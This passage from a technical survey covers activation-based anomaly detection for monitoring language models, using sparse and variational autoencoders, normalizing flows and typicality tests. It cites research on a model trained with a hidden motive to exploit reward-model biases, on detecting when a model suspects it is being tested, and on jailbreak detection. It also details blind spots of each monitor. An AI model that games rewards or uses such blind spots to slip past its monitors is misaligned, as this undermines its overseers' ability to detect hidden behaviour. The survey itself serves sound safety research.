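| (3, 3, 0), a new mixture of familiar directions | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| (0, 0, 3), an unfamiliar direction | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| (50, 0, 0), a familiar direction at an unusual length | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reconstruction error flags the unfamiliar direction with either encoder. The mixture shows up in the TopK model's reconstruction error but in the ReLU model's feature count. A TopK model normally uses all k features on every input, so its feature count carries almost no information. Suresh and colleagues therefore used only SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the code entries.

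An engineer can also flag features that were never active on the trusted set. This helps when the dictionary was learned from broader data than the trusted set. If the dictionary included (0, 0, 1), the SAE would reconstruct the unfamiliar activation perfectly with one active feature, and only the identity of that feature would indicate an anomaly.

Rare features make this score hard to calibrate. A feature that is active on 1 in 10,000 normal tokens has a 37% chance of never appearing in a trusted set of 10,000 independent tokens. If the dictionary has 1,000 such features, about 370 will be missing from the trusted set. Together they would cause false alarms on nearly 4% of new normal tokens.

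The remaining option is to compare the whole code with trusted codes, for example by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two codes point in the same direction. The mixture's code (3, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the code of either normal type. But cosine similarity ignores length, as does scaling activations to length 1, so (50, 0, 0) still looks perfectly normal.

Real SAEs may be more sensitive to activation length than this example suggests. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that reconstructions from one widely used family of SAEs are about 10% shorter than the original activations. The squared error is therefore at least about 1% of the activation's squared length. If reconstructions are also 10% shorter outside the training data, this part of the error is 100 times larger for an activation ten times as long.

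### Combining error with rare features

Suresh and colleagues combined two of these signals into what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i was active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on half the examples has a weight of 0 and one active on 1 in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9. The weight becomes infinite for a feature that was never active, so pᵢ needs a minimum value.

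They tested the score on a small language model trained only on simple, cleanly spelled children's stories. The anomalies were the same kind of story with typing errors. The model read text one character at a time, so an error could not change how the text split into tokens. When every word contained an error, the model's activations used nearly 30% more SAE features than on clean text.

| Score | AUROC, errors in 20% of words | AUROC, errors in 80% of words |
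|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Uncertainty of the model's predictions (entropy) | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At the lower error rate, the energy score and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of −0.07, so they were measuring different things. A detector that used both might do better than either alone. With errors in 80% of words, the correlation rose to 0.66, probably because a large enough anomaly raises almost any score.

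The test behind these results was unusually clean because the model's training data contained essentially no typing errors. Llama 3.1 8B was presumably trained on many, and its scores for stories with and without them overlapped more. Typing errors are also usually harmless, so an operator looking for unusual processing would count most of these detections as false alarms.

The result was weaker for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Suresh and colleagues tried 9,938 of them on Llama 3.1 8B, and 4,571 succeeded. A detector that used only the number of extra active features could tell successful attempts from failed ones with 67.8% accuracy. This may well be harder than separating jailbreaks from ordinary requests, since successful and failed attempts are both attacks.

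The energy score has the advantage of not depending on any particular feature. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that training the same SAE with different random seeds can produce very different features. A rule such as "flag any input that activates feature 4,012" would therefore have to be rebuilt after every training run. The energy score gave nearly identical results with three random starting points.

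### Reconstruction error on ordinary text

Engels and colleagues found that an SAE's error on normal text has a great deal of structure, so a pattern in the error does not by itself suggest an anomaly. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and used a linear formula to predict the squared length of the error from the activation. For most of the SAEs, the formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variation. Predictions were worse in the first and last few layers.

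On ordinary text, then, ranking activations by their error is nearly the same as ranking them by their position along a single direction. Much of a high anomaly score may just reflect the kind of text being processed. An engineer could fit the same linear formula on the trusted set and use only the unexplained part of the error as the score. But this would also remove part of the signal from any anomaly that moves activations along that direction.

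The direction of the error is also partly predictable. A linear map from the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. This suggests that SAEs mostly fail to learn some groups of directions, and that an anomaly in one of those groups would be harder to detect because normal activations also produce large errors there.

A bigger dictionary doesn't fully solve this. Large SAEs had high errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear map could predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total error slightly but left this part almost unchanged.

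Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. A threshold set on long documents could therefore be too lenient for short prompts, so calibration should use inputs similar in length to those being screened.

### The missing-feature objection

A common objection to SAE detectors is that a dictionary trained only on normal data has no feature for a new anomaly. The SAE would need examples of a hidden behaviour to learn a feature for it, and the engineer doesn't have any.

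*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's training data included documents about a made-up study of biases in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An SAE trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented bias in reward models. In earlier work, AI agents investigating the model succeeded when they used an SAE trained on the made-up documents and failed when they used one trained without them.

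If the autoencoder has no feature for a new direction, the detector can still detect the anomaly from a higher reconstruction error, provided the direction is far from every known one. If the direction has a cosine of 0.8 with an existing feature, that feature alone can reconstruct 64% of its squared length, leaving only 36% as error. Several features together may reconstruct more.

An anomaly may add an unfamiliar component that is small compared with the SAE's normal reconstruction error. If an SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained on normal text and the anomaly adds a component worth another 2%, the error rises to 17%, an increase that could easily be lost in the variation between ordinary tokens. A dense autoencoder can also flag unfamiliar directions and may be simpler to train, so this ability is no particular reason to choose a sparse one.

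A second reply is that anomalies may combine familiar features in unfamiliar ways, like the mixture (3, 3, 0) above. Here sparsity could help, because it is easier to describe which features normally occur together when few are active at once. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind, though to find groups of related features rather than anomalies:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

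Each sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not. The number hᵢ accounts for how common the feature is, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j tend to be active together or separately. The first sum runs over pairs. Fitting this model revealed groups of features that a comparison of feature directions missed. An engineer could fit the model to trusted codes and flag sets of features with a low probability. This would be hard to scale because 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs, and the two features in most pairs will rarely or never be active together in a trusted set.

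The third reply is to train the SAE on untrusted data as well, then use the trusted set only to decide which features are normal. The dictionary can then contain a feature for the anomaly, and the detector flags that feature because it is never active on trusted inputs. This works only offline, and the anomaly has to be common enough for the SAE to learn a feature for it. A single dangerous input among a billion tokens would have almost no effect on training.

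Training an SAE on untrusted data makes reconstruction error less useful, because the SAE learns to reconstruct the anomalies in that data. An engineer who trains on such data should compute anomaly scores from the SAE's features instead.

### Comparing codes: the SAID method

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) built a detector called SAID that uses only codes. They tested it on a vision transformer (ViT) and on ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories of photographs.

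SAID trains a separate TopK SAE on the activations of each chosen layer, using only normal images. For the ViT, it used four layers and gave each SAE 2,048 features, of which 128 were active in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. SAID then computes the average code for each category at each layer, which gives 4,000 averages.

To score a new image, SAID first takes the category that the classifier predicts. At each layer l, it measures the cosine between the image's code zₗ and the average code μₗ for that category:

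sₗ = (zₗ · μₗ) / (‖zₗ‖ ‖μₗ‖)

SAID averages sₗ over the layers to get a final score and flags the image if this score is too low. It uses the decoder only during training, so the score does not include reconstruction error. SAID can therefore miss an anomaly in a direction that the encoder ignores, even if the SAE reconstructs the activation badly.

The main test used eight collections of images whose content doesn't belong to any ImageNet category. The table compares SAID with the baseline that had the highest average AUROC on each network. As before, the threshold for the last column flags 5% of normal images.

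| Network | Detector | Average AUROC | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | SAID | 0.924 | 26.4% |
| ViT | Mahalanobis distance | 0.894 | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50 | SAID | 0.896 | 30.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ViM, which combines a PCA residual with the classifier's outputs | 0.893 | 29.3% |

SAID was clearly better than the baselines on the ViT, but about equal to ViM on ResNet-50. Much of its lead on the ViT came from handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and chest X-rays, which look nothing like ordinary photographs. Without those three collections, its average AUROC was 0.889 and the best baseline's was 0.875. On the hardest collection, which contains categories closely related to those in ImageNet, SAID and the best baseline both scored 0.726 on the ViT. On ResNet-50, SAID scored 0.643 on that collection, while a method that uses the classifier's largest output scored 0.725.

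Karmacharya and colleagues also found that using several layers instead of only the last one raised the AUROC on every collection, including those that showed ordinary categories in corrupted or restyled images. Among single layers, earlier ones worked best for textures and corrupted photographs, while the final layer worked best for one collection of unfamiliar objects and for artistic renderings of familiar ones.

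Some of SAID's advantage therefore comes from using more layers, which doesn't require an SAE. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the most similar normal examples, gained even more from the extra layers, whether it used SAE codes or raw activations. SAID still had higher scores overall, and it stores far less data. Adding layers sometimes worsened the results of a variant of Mahalanobis distance.

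Extreme sparsity didn't seem to help either. Detection improved as the number of active features rose, until it levelled off at about 448. Enlarging the dictionary beyond 1,024 features made little difference. Cosine similarity worked better than the other measures tried, which suggests that the pattern of active features matters more than their overall strength.

SAEs can also help an operator understand an alarm. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to label each feature from the images that activated it most, then to judge whether the labels fitted new images. The labels of active features fitted normal images better than anomalous ones, especially in later layers. An operator could see, for example, that a flagged photograph had activated features for objects that aren't in it.

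Applying SAID to a language model would require a replacement for the predicted category. The next token is one candidate, but very different kinds of processing can produce the same token. Average codes for each task or topic might work better, provided the trusted set covers all of those tasks or topics.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary text as its bottleneck. One language model takes an activation and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second language model produces a reconstruction of the activation from the description alone. In effect, an activation counts as normal if the second model can recover it from the first model's description.

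Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained two copies of the model under study on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages, which explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, which raised the variance explained to 60% to 80%. The method scales every activation to length 1 beforehand, which again hides unusual lengths.

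The descriptions often got the general theme of the text right but invented names, quotations and other details. Removing true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

An NLA can reconstruct activations well even when very few of its claims are plausible. An NLA trained in the usual way on the model Qwen2.5-7B explained 70% of the variance, and one that started from deliberately false descriptions explained 68%. At the end of training, a grader judged only 0.7% of the latter's claims to be plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. The false descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA that started from descriptions of the final token alone reached 67%. A few correct details may therefore be enough to reconstruct most of the activation.

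Neither group tested an NLA's reconstruction error as an anomaly score, and it would probably be hard to use as one. The NLA leaves at least a fifth of the variance unexplained on normal text, so an anomaly would have to stand out from a lot of background error. The descriptions are sampled randomly, so the same activation can get a different score each time. Generating hundreds of tokens for each activation is also too slow for continuous monitoring.

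An NLA might reconstruct an anomaly well because it starts as a copy of the model under study. In the experiment with the hidden motive, the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the made-up study of reward models even though its training text never mentioned the study, apparently because the NLA had retained knowledge of it from the original model. This partly answers the missing-feature objection for someone reading the descriptions, but it could make the reconstruction error less informative.

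A monitor could search the descriptions for worrying themes instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to find out when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing tests. However, the operator has to choose the themes in advance, which an anomaly score is supposed to make unnecessary.

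## Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a probability model to an autoencoder. The model includes a fixed distribution over codes, called the prior, so the detector can penalize an activation for an unusual code as well as for a large reconstruction error. In effect, a VAE models normal activations as codes drawn from the prior and passed through the decoder, plus random noise.

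### The evidence lower bound

The prior p(z) is usually a standard Gaussian, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder turns a code z into a point h(z), and the model assumes that the activation x equals h(z) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each entry. This defines a density p(x|z). The density p(x) is the average of p(x|z) over codes drawn from the prior, but this average has no simple formula when the decoder is a neural network.

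The encoder makes the problem manageable. For each activation, it outputs a mean mᵢ and a variance vᵢ for every code entry. These define a Gaussian q(z|x), which approximates the true distribution p(z|x) of codes that could have produced x. Since p(x) = p(x, z)/p(z|x), taking logarithms and averaging over codes drawn from q gives:

log p(x) = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The last term is a KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, so the first term can't exceed log p(x). That first term is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which training maximizes. Splitting p(x, z) into p(x|z)p(z) turns it into a reconstruction term minus a penalty for codes far from the prior:

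ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The anomaly score is the negative of the ELBO. With Gaussian distributions and a fixed σ², it equals the following, plus a constant:

s(x) = E‖x − h(z)‖²/(2σ²) + ½ Σ (mᵢ² + vᵢ − 1 − log vᵢ)

The score is in nats, and each extra nat corresponds to a density about 2.7 times lower. A code whose mean is 10 units from the prior mean adds 10²/2 = 50 nats to the score.

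### A bounded acceptance region

Scoring with the full ELBO limits the acceptance region, whatever function the decoder computes. Suppose the detector accepts activations whose negative ELBO, including the constant, is at most τ. The ELBO never exceeds log p(x), so every accepted activation has a density of at least e^(−τ). Densities integrate to 1, so the region has a volume of at most e^τ. If σ² is fixed, the region also can't extend to infinity, as a plain autoencoder's can, because p(x) is an average of Gaussians of fixed width and falls to zero far from the origin.

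This guarantee does not restrict the region's shape. The region can still be large and include places where no normal activation occurs. The guarantee also depends on the second term of the score, so the region may be unbounded if an engineer trains a VAE but scores only its reconstructions.

### Probabilistic PCA

If the decoder is linear, h(z) = Wz + μ, the model is probabilistic PCA, and the activations have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance WWᵀ + σ²I. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best linear VAE recovers this model exactly, with an ELBO equal to log p(x).

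The best W spans the same d directions that PCA keeps, and the best σ² is the average variance of the discarded directions. With cᵢ and λᵢ again standing for an activation's deviation and the normal variance along direction i, the score is, up to a constant:

½ × [(sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ over kept directions) + (PCA reconstruction error)/σ²]

This score combines distance within the subspace and distance from it. It is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, except that all discarded directions share one variance.

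In the earlier example with variances of 9, 1 and 0.01, a detector that keeps two directions has σ² = 0.01. A deviation of 0.5 along the third direction adds 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 nats to the anomaly score. The deviation of 30 along the first direction, which PCA reconstructs perfectly, adds 50 nats. A threshold of about 3.9 nats flags 5% of normal activations, so the detector catches both deviations. If it keeps only the first direction, σ² rises to 0.505 and the deviation of 0.5 adds only 0.25 nats, so the detector misses it.

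### The decoder's assumed noise

Engineers often fix σ² instead of learning it, and Lucas and colleagues note that many public implementations set it to 1. The value of σ² determines how much a reconstruction error counts relative to an unusual code.

| Deviation | Cost at σ² = 0.01 | Cost at σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual of 0.5 | 12.5 nats | 0.125 nats |
| Code mean 10 units from the prior mean | 50 nats | 50 nats |

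With σ² = 1, the detector in the example treats the third direction as having a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1. The 5% threshold is now about 3 nats, so a deviation along that direction must reach about 2.4, or 24 times the actual standard deviation, to raise an alarm by itself.

The assumed noise variance, σ², is easy to overlook. Code that minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + β × KL implicitly sets it to β/2. Rescaling the activations also changes its value in the original units. For example, dividing all activations by 25 while leaving σ² at 1 makes the assumed variance 625 in the original units.

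Even with the right σ², an unusual code can go undetected when the score is a sum over thousands of entries. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries and the linear model fits them perfectly. Normal scores then have a standard deviation of about 45 nats, and the 5% threshold is about 74 nats above the average. An activation that is ordinary except for a code 10 units from the prior mean gets an extra 50 nats, so it will pass as normal about 70% of the time. A separate threshold on the code term would catch it, because with 100 code entries that threshold would be only about 12 nats above the term's average.

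### Reconstruction probability

*Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (An and Cho, 2015) describes an early VAE detector that uses only the first term of the ELBO. The detector draws several codes from q(z|x) for each input. For each code, the decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of the input. The reconstruction probability is the average log density of the input under these distributions, and the detector flags inputs for which it is low.

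The learned variances improve on plain reconstruction error because they let the detector tolerate large errors in entries that normally vary a lot. An and Cho also expected anomalies to have more uncertain codes, which would lower the anomalies' scores further. For continuous data the score is a density, which changes with the units of measurement, so it needs calibration like any other score, although An and Cho argue that a probability makes thresholds more objective because 1% means the same for any data.

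In the linear example, the code penalty accounts for almost all of the 50 nats for the deviation of 30, and the reconstruction term contributes less than 0.1 nats. A detector based on reconstruction probability, which leaves out the code penalty, would therefore miss this anomaly, just as PCA does.

An and Cho ran the same held-out-digit test that Yoon and colleagues later used for normalized autoencoders. The average AUROC was 0.731 for the VAE, 0.685 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.588 for PCA. When the digit 1 was the anomaly, the VAE scored only 0.136, about the same as the autoencoder. A 1 is a single vertical stroke, and the VAE had learned to reconstruct such strokes by training on the other digits.

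The more recent *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) keeps both terms. It splits the score into a reconstruction probability for each variable and a KL term, so an analyst can see which variables made a survey response unusual. In a test on synthetic data, the VAE with mixed effects, which are terms that typically account for differences between respondents, found 48% of the planted anomalies. Mahalanobis distance, the standard baseline, found 29%, and the VAE without mixed effects did hardly better, at 30%.

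### Posterior collapse

VAEs often leave part of the code unused. In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution as the prior for some code entries, whatever the input. Those entries contain only random noise, and the decoder learns to ignore them.

In the linear model, the decoder column for direction i has length √(λᵢ − σ²), so a direction gets a code entry only if its variance λᵢ exceeds the assumed noise variance σ². Lucas and colleagues tested whether the same holds for nonlinear VAEs, using handwritten digits and a code with 200 entries. They counted an entry as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats on at least 99% of inputs. About 90% of entries collapsed with σ² fixed at 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01.

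Lucas and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, training on the ELBO adds no local maxima beyond those of the exact likelihood. This is evidence against the common view that posterior collapse comes from the ELBO's KL term, which rewards codes that match the prior. Too large a σ² can cause collapse even when the model is trained on the exact likelihood. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) points out that overly powerful decoders can't explain collapse in the linear case either, since linear decoders have limited capacity.

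Collapse changes which anomalies a detector can catch. If a direction has no code entry, any deviation along it counts only as reconstruction error, with a weight set by σ². When the direction's normal variance is much smaller than σ², that weight is too low and the detector misses anomalies along it. Training a nonlinear model can also settle on a solution that leaves a high-variance direction out of the code. Normal activations then have large errors, which raises the threshold for detecting deviations in other directions. If every entry collapses, the decoder always outputs the same point, and the detector measures only the distance from that point.

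Learning σ² along with the network helps, but the starting value still matters. In the digit experiments, σ² ended between about 1.2 and 1.3 for all five starting values, but the share of collapsed entries ranged from 23% to 74%. In the model with the best ELBO, 48% of entries had collapsed, so some collapse may just mean that the code was larger than necessary. An engineer can check for collapse by measuring each entry's KL divergence on the trusted set, then retrain from several starting values and compare the ELBOs on held-out trusted activations.

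### Two repairs from image detection

In 2020 and 2021, researchers proposed new VAE scores because the ELBO often failed on images. VAEs can give anomalous images a higher likelihood than normal ones. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) trained a VAE on images of clothing and used handwritten digits as anomalies. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.201, far worse than chance. The VAE also reconstructed the digits surprisingly well.

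An alternative score, likelihood regret, measures how well the encoder handles a particular input. The detector computes the ELBO, then holds the decoder fixed and adjusts the encoder to maximize the ELBO for that input. The score is the increase in the ELBO. Training has already made the encoder nearly optimal for normal inputs, so the ELBO should increase only a little for them and more for foreign inputs.

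*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a VAE with several levels of codes, z₁ to z_L. The lowest codes describe details such as edges, which look similar across many kinds of image, and the highest describe the overall content. The lowest codes have the most entries, so they dominate the ELBO and make differences in content hard to detect from it.

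To correct for this, Havtorn and colleagues compute a second bound, L^(>k). It takes the codes above level k from the input as usual, but draws the k lowest from the distribution that the model predicts from the higher codes. The anomaly score is the ordinary ELBO minus this bound. The score is higher the more the model has to copy an image's details, rather than rely on the high-level codes, to reconstruct it.

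| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Likelihood regret | Hierarchical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.984 |
| Small colour photographs | House numbers | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.891 |

The likelihood figures come from Xiao and colleagues. The hierarchical VAE's ELBO scored 0.268 on the first test, so several levels of codes did not fix the problem without the new score.

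Likelihood regret was weaker on harder anomalies. With the colour photographs as normal data, its AUROC was 0.714 on celebrities' faces and 0.691 on scenes. It also works only if the decoder stays fixed. When Xiao and colleagues optimized the decoder too, the AUROC on handwritten digits fell to 0.124, because the model could then adapt to almost any image.

A more basic limitation is that likelihood regret detects anomalies only when the encoder fails to generalize to them. In the best linear VAE, the encoder gives the exact distribution of codes for every activation, normal or not. Likelihood regret is then always zero, even for the deviation of 30 that lowers the ELBO by 50 nats. An engineer should therefore use likelihood regret alongside the ELBO. Computing it took up to 0.3 seconds per image in the original experiments, which could be too slow for a monitor that scores every token.

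The hierarchical results are somewhat optimistic, because Havtorn and colleagues chose the k that gave the highest AUROC on each set of anomalies. For practical use, they suggest computing the score for every k and flagging an input if any score is unusual, but each extra test adds false alarms. They also acknowledge that the score would probably miss anomalies that differ from normal data only in low-level details. It is unclear which level a backdoor would affect, or whether a single activation vector has levels comparable to the edges and objects in an image.

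### Clusters in language-model activations

A standard Gaussian prior has a single peak, which is a problem if normal activations form several clusters. In the earlier example with clusters at (10, 10) and (−10, −10), a linear VAE with a one-number code maps the origin to 0, where the prior peaks. Like Mahalanobis distance, it therefore rates the origin as more normal than either cluster. A nonlinear decoder can reduce the problem by changing its output rapidly around a code of 0, but only if it learns to do so during training.

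Language models do seem to have many clusters. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a mixture of factor analyzers to 100 million activations from each of several layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. This model is a close relative of probabilistic PCA that uses many Gaussians instead of one:

p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Each region k has its own share πₖ of the activations, centre μₖ and ten directions of variation Wₖ. All regions share the noise variances Ψ, which can differ between entries. Some regions contained a single word, such as "in", in different contexts, while others covered broad themes such as films or emotions.

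Shafran and colleagues used the mixture to interpret and steer language models, but it would also suit anomaly detection. It gives an exact density without relying on an encoder, which could introduce errors, and it would assign a low density to the gap between two clusters. The main drawback is its size. With 32,000 regions, the mixture for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 billion parameters.

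### Variational models fitted to activations

A VAE also tends to use the same code entries for every activation, so, like PCA, it could accept mixtures of directions that never occur together in normal data. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, explain that an unused entry contains random noise, which the decoder must ignore to avoid spoiling the reconstruction. A decoder that ignores an entry for some inputs tends to ignore it for all of them. In a test with three separate four-dimensional subspaces, the VAE used 13 entries for every point.

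Lu and colleagues propose a hybrid called VAEase, which multiplies each code entry by one minus its standard deviation before decoding. Entries that contain only noise have a standard deviation near 1, so the multiplication brings them close to zero, and the decoder can use different entries for different inputs. The researchers compared the models on about 2.1 million activations, each with 512 entries, from a small Pythia language model.

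| Model | Reconstruction error | Average active code entries |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

The ordinary VAE had the largest error despite using the most entries. This suggests it poorly matches the structure of these activations, though a lower error on normal data doesn't guarantee better detection.

Adding a VAE's random codes to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can make it much worse at reconstructing activations. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such models on the residual stream of a one-layer language model. A standard TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance in the activations, while the version with random codes explained at most 33%. Removing the KL term raised this only to 35%, so the randomness caused nearly all of the drop.

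The noise changed which features were in the top k. The k-th and next-largest entries usually differed by about 0.0001, and the noise was at least 80 times larger than this gap. Two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 active features, compared with 32 expected by chance. An anomaly score based on those features would change from one pass to the next.

Public implementations avoid this by default because they fix the code variance at 1 and skip random sampling. The KL term then reduces to ½ Σ mᵢ², and Baker and Li show that the model is just a TopK SAE with a penalty on the squared size of its code. Engineers who download a "variational" SAE should check whether it samples codes.

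*VIB-Probe* (2026) uses a variational bottleneck to detect hallucinations in models that process images and text. It compresses the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, into a code with a standard Gaussian prior. It trains the code to predict whether each token is a hallucination rather than to reconstruct the activations, so it needs labelled examples of hallucinations.

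## Normalizing flows and diffusion models

A normalizing flow computes an activation's density exactly, whereas a VAE gives only a lower bound. The flow can do this because it maps each activation x to a code z = f(x) with the same number of entries, from which x can be recovered exactly. A diffusion model instead learns to remove noise. Neither model assumes that normal activations lie near a flat surface or combine a few directions, so in principle both can fit a distribution of almost any shape.

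### How a flow computes density

Training adjusts f until the codes of normal activations roughly follow a standard Gaussian, whose density p_Z has a simple formula. The density of an activation x can then be computed from the density of its code. In the simplest case, x is a single number and f stretches a short interval around it to r times its length. An activation falls in the original interval exactly when its code falls in the stretched one, so both have the same probability. Probability over a short interval is density times length, so p(x) = r × p_Z(f(x)).

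With many entries, r is the factor by which f expands small volumes around x. It equals the absolute determinant of the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of each code entry with respect to each activation entry. Taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Computing the determinant of a general 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for every activation would take too long, so engineers often build flows from coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the vector into two halves, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with (b + t(a)) × exp(s(a)), where a neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from a. The layer is easy to undo because a is still available afterwards, and its log determinant is the sum of the entries of s(a). Successive layers alternate which half they change.

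For example, suppose activations have two entries. On the trusted set, the first entry, a, follows a standard Gaussian, and the second is a² plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the points lie near a parabola. One coupling layer that adds t(a) = −a² to the second entry and then multiplies the result by exp(s) = 10 maps this distribution to an exact standard Gaussian.

| Activation | Code | Log density below the peak | Mahalanobis distance |
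|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), on the curve | (1, 0) | 0.5 nats | 1.0 |
| (3, 9), far along the curve | (3, 0) | 4.5 nats | 6.4 |
| (0, 1), inside the bend | (0, 10) | 50 nats | 0 |

The point inside the bend is the mean of the trusted data, so it is the most normal point by Mahalanobis distance, but the flow gives it a density about e⁵⁰ times lower than its peak density.

If f is linear, the determinant is the same everywhere and ‖z‖² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so density and code distance rank activations in the same order. In a nonlinear flow, the determinant can vary from point to point, so the two rankings can differ.

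A flow reconstructs every activation perfectly, so its main anomaly score has to be density instead of reconstruction error. Density is not the same as normality, but there is a good argument for using it. Of all acceptance regions that contain 95% of normal activations, the one made up of the highest-density points has the smallest volume, which seems to leave the least room for anomalies.

### Density depends on the coordinates

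A standard Gaussian has a density of 0.399 at 0 and 0.054 at 2. Suppose the same quantity is recorded on a new scale that stretches the interval from −1 to 1 tenfold and shifts everything else outwards. The density at 0 falls to 0.040, while the old point 2 moves to 11 and keeps its density of 0.054. The old point 2 now has a higher density than 0, even though the same cases occur with the same probabilities.

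Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that an invertible change of coordinates loses no information, so it shouldn't change which cases count as anomalies. But they prove that such a change can turn the densities into almost anything. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, one such change replaces the last entry of x with the integral of p/s along that entry and leaves the other entries alone. This stretches space by a factor of p/s, so the new density is p ÷ (p/s) = s. This holds even when the true density p is known exactly, so better training can't solve the problem.

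Distance in the code has the same weakness. Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. Two flows could therefore both map the trusted activations to a perfect Gaussian but place different activations far from its centre.

Rotating a language model's residual stream or rescaling its entries multiplies every density by the same constant, so the ranking of activations by density stays the same. Nonlinear changes of coordinates can change this ranking, and the layers of a network are nonlinear. Perfect density models at two different layers could therefore rank the same prompts differently, even if no information were lost between the layers.

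Dividing by a second density removes the dependence on coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. An engineer could fit one flow to the trusted set and another to activations from general text, then flag activations that are much less likely under the first than under the second. The second flow's distribution, the background, is an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. Using plain density amounts to an implicit guess that the background is uniform.

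### Density and typicality in 4,096 dimensions

The second problem appears even if the coordinates stay fixed. A standard Gaussian with 4,096 entries has its highest density at the origin, but almost all its samples lie about 64 units away. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 4,096 squared entries that average 1 each, so it averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The length is therefore about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The log density is 2,048 nats lower at that radius than at the origin, but samples still fall there because the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows in proportion to r⁴⁰⁹⁵.

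A detector that flags the lowest-density 5% of normal activations would set its threshold at a radius of about 65.2 and accept every code inside it. A code at radius 32 would pass, although normal activations practically never produce one. Mahalanobis distance has the same problem if the detector flags only large values. An anomaly that suppressed most of the usual variation in an activation would move the activation towards the mean and make it look more normal.

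This also depends partly on the choice of coordinates. If the engineer describes each code by its length r and its direction, the density of the length is proportional to r⁴⁰⁹⁵ exp(−r²/2), which peaks at 64.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test that flags inputs whose density p(x) under the model is unusually high or unusually low. The test computes the average of −log p(x) over the training data. The anomaly score for a new batch of M inputs is the absolute difference between the batch's average and the training average. To set the threshold, the test repeatedly draws M inputs from held-out normal data, scores each draw, and takes the 99th percentile of the scores.

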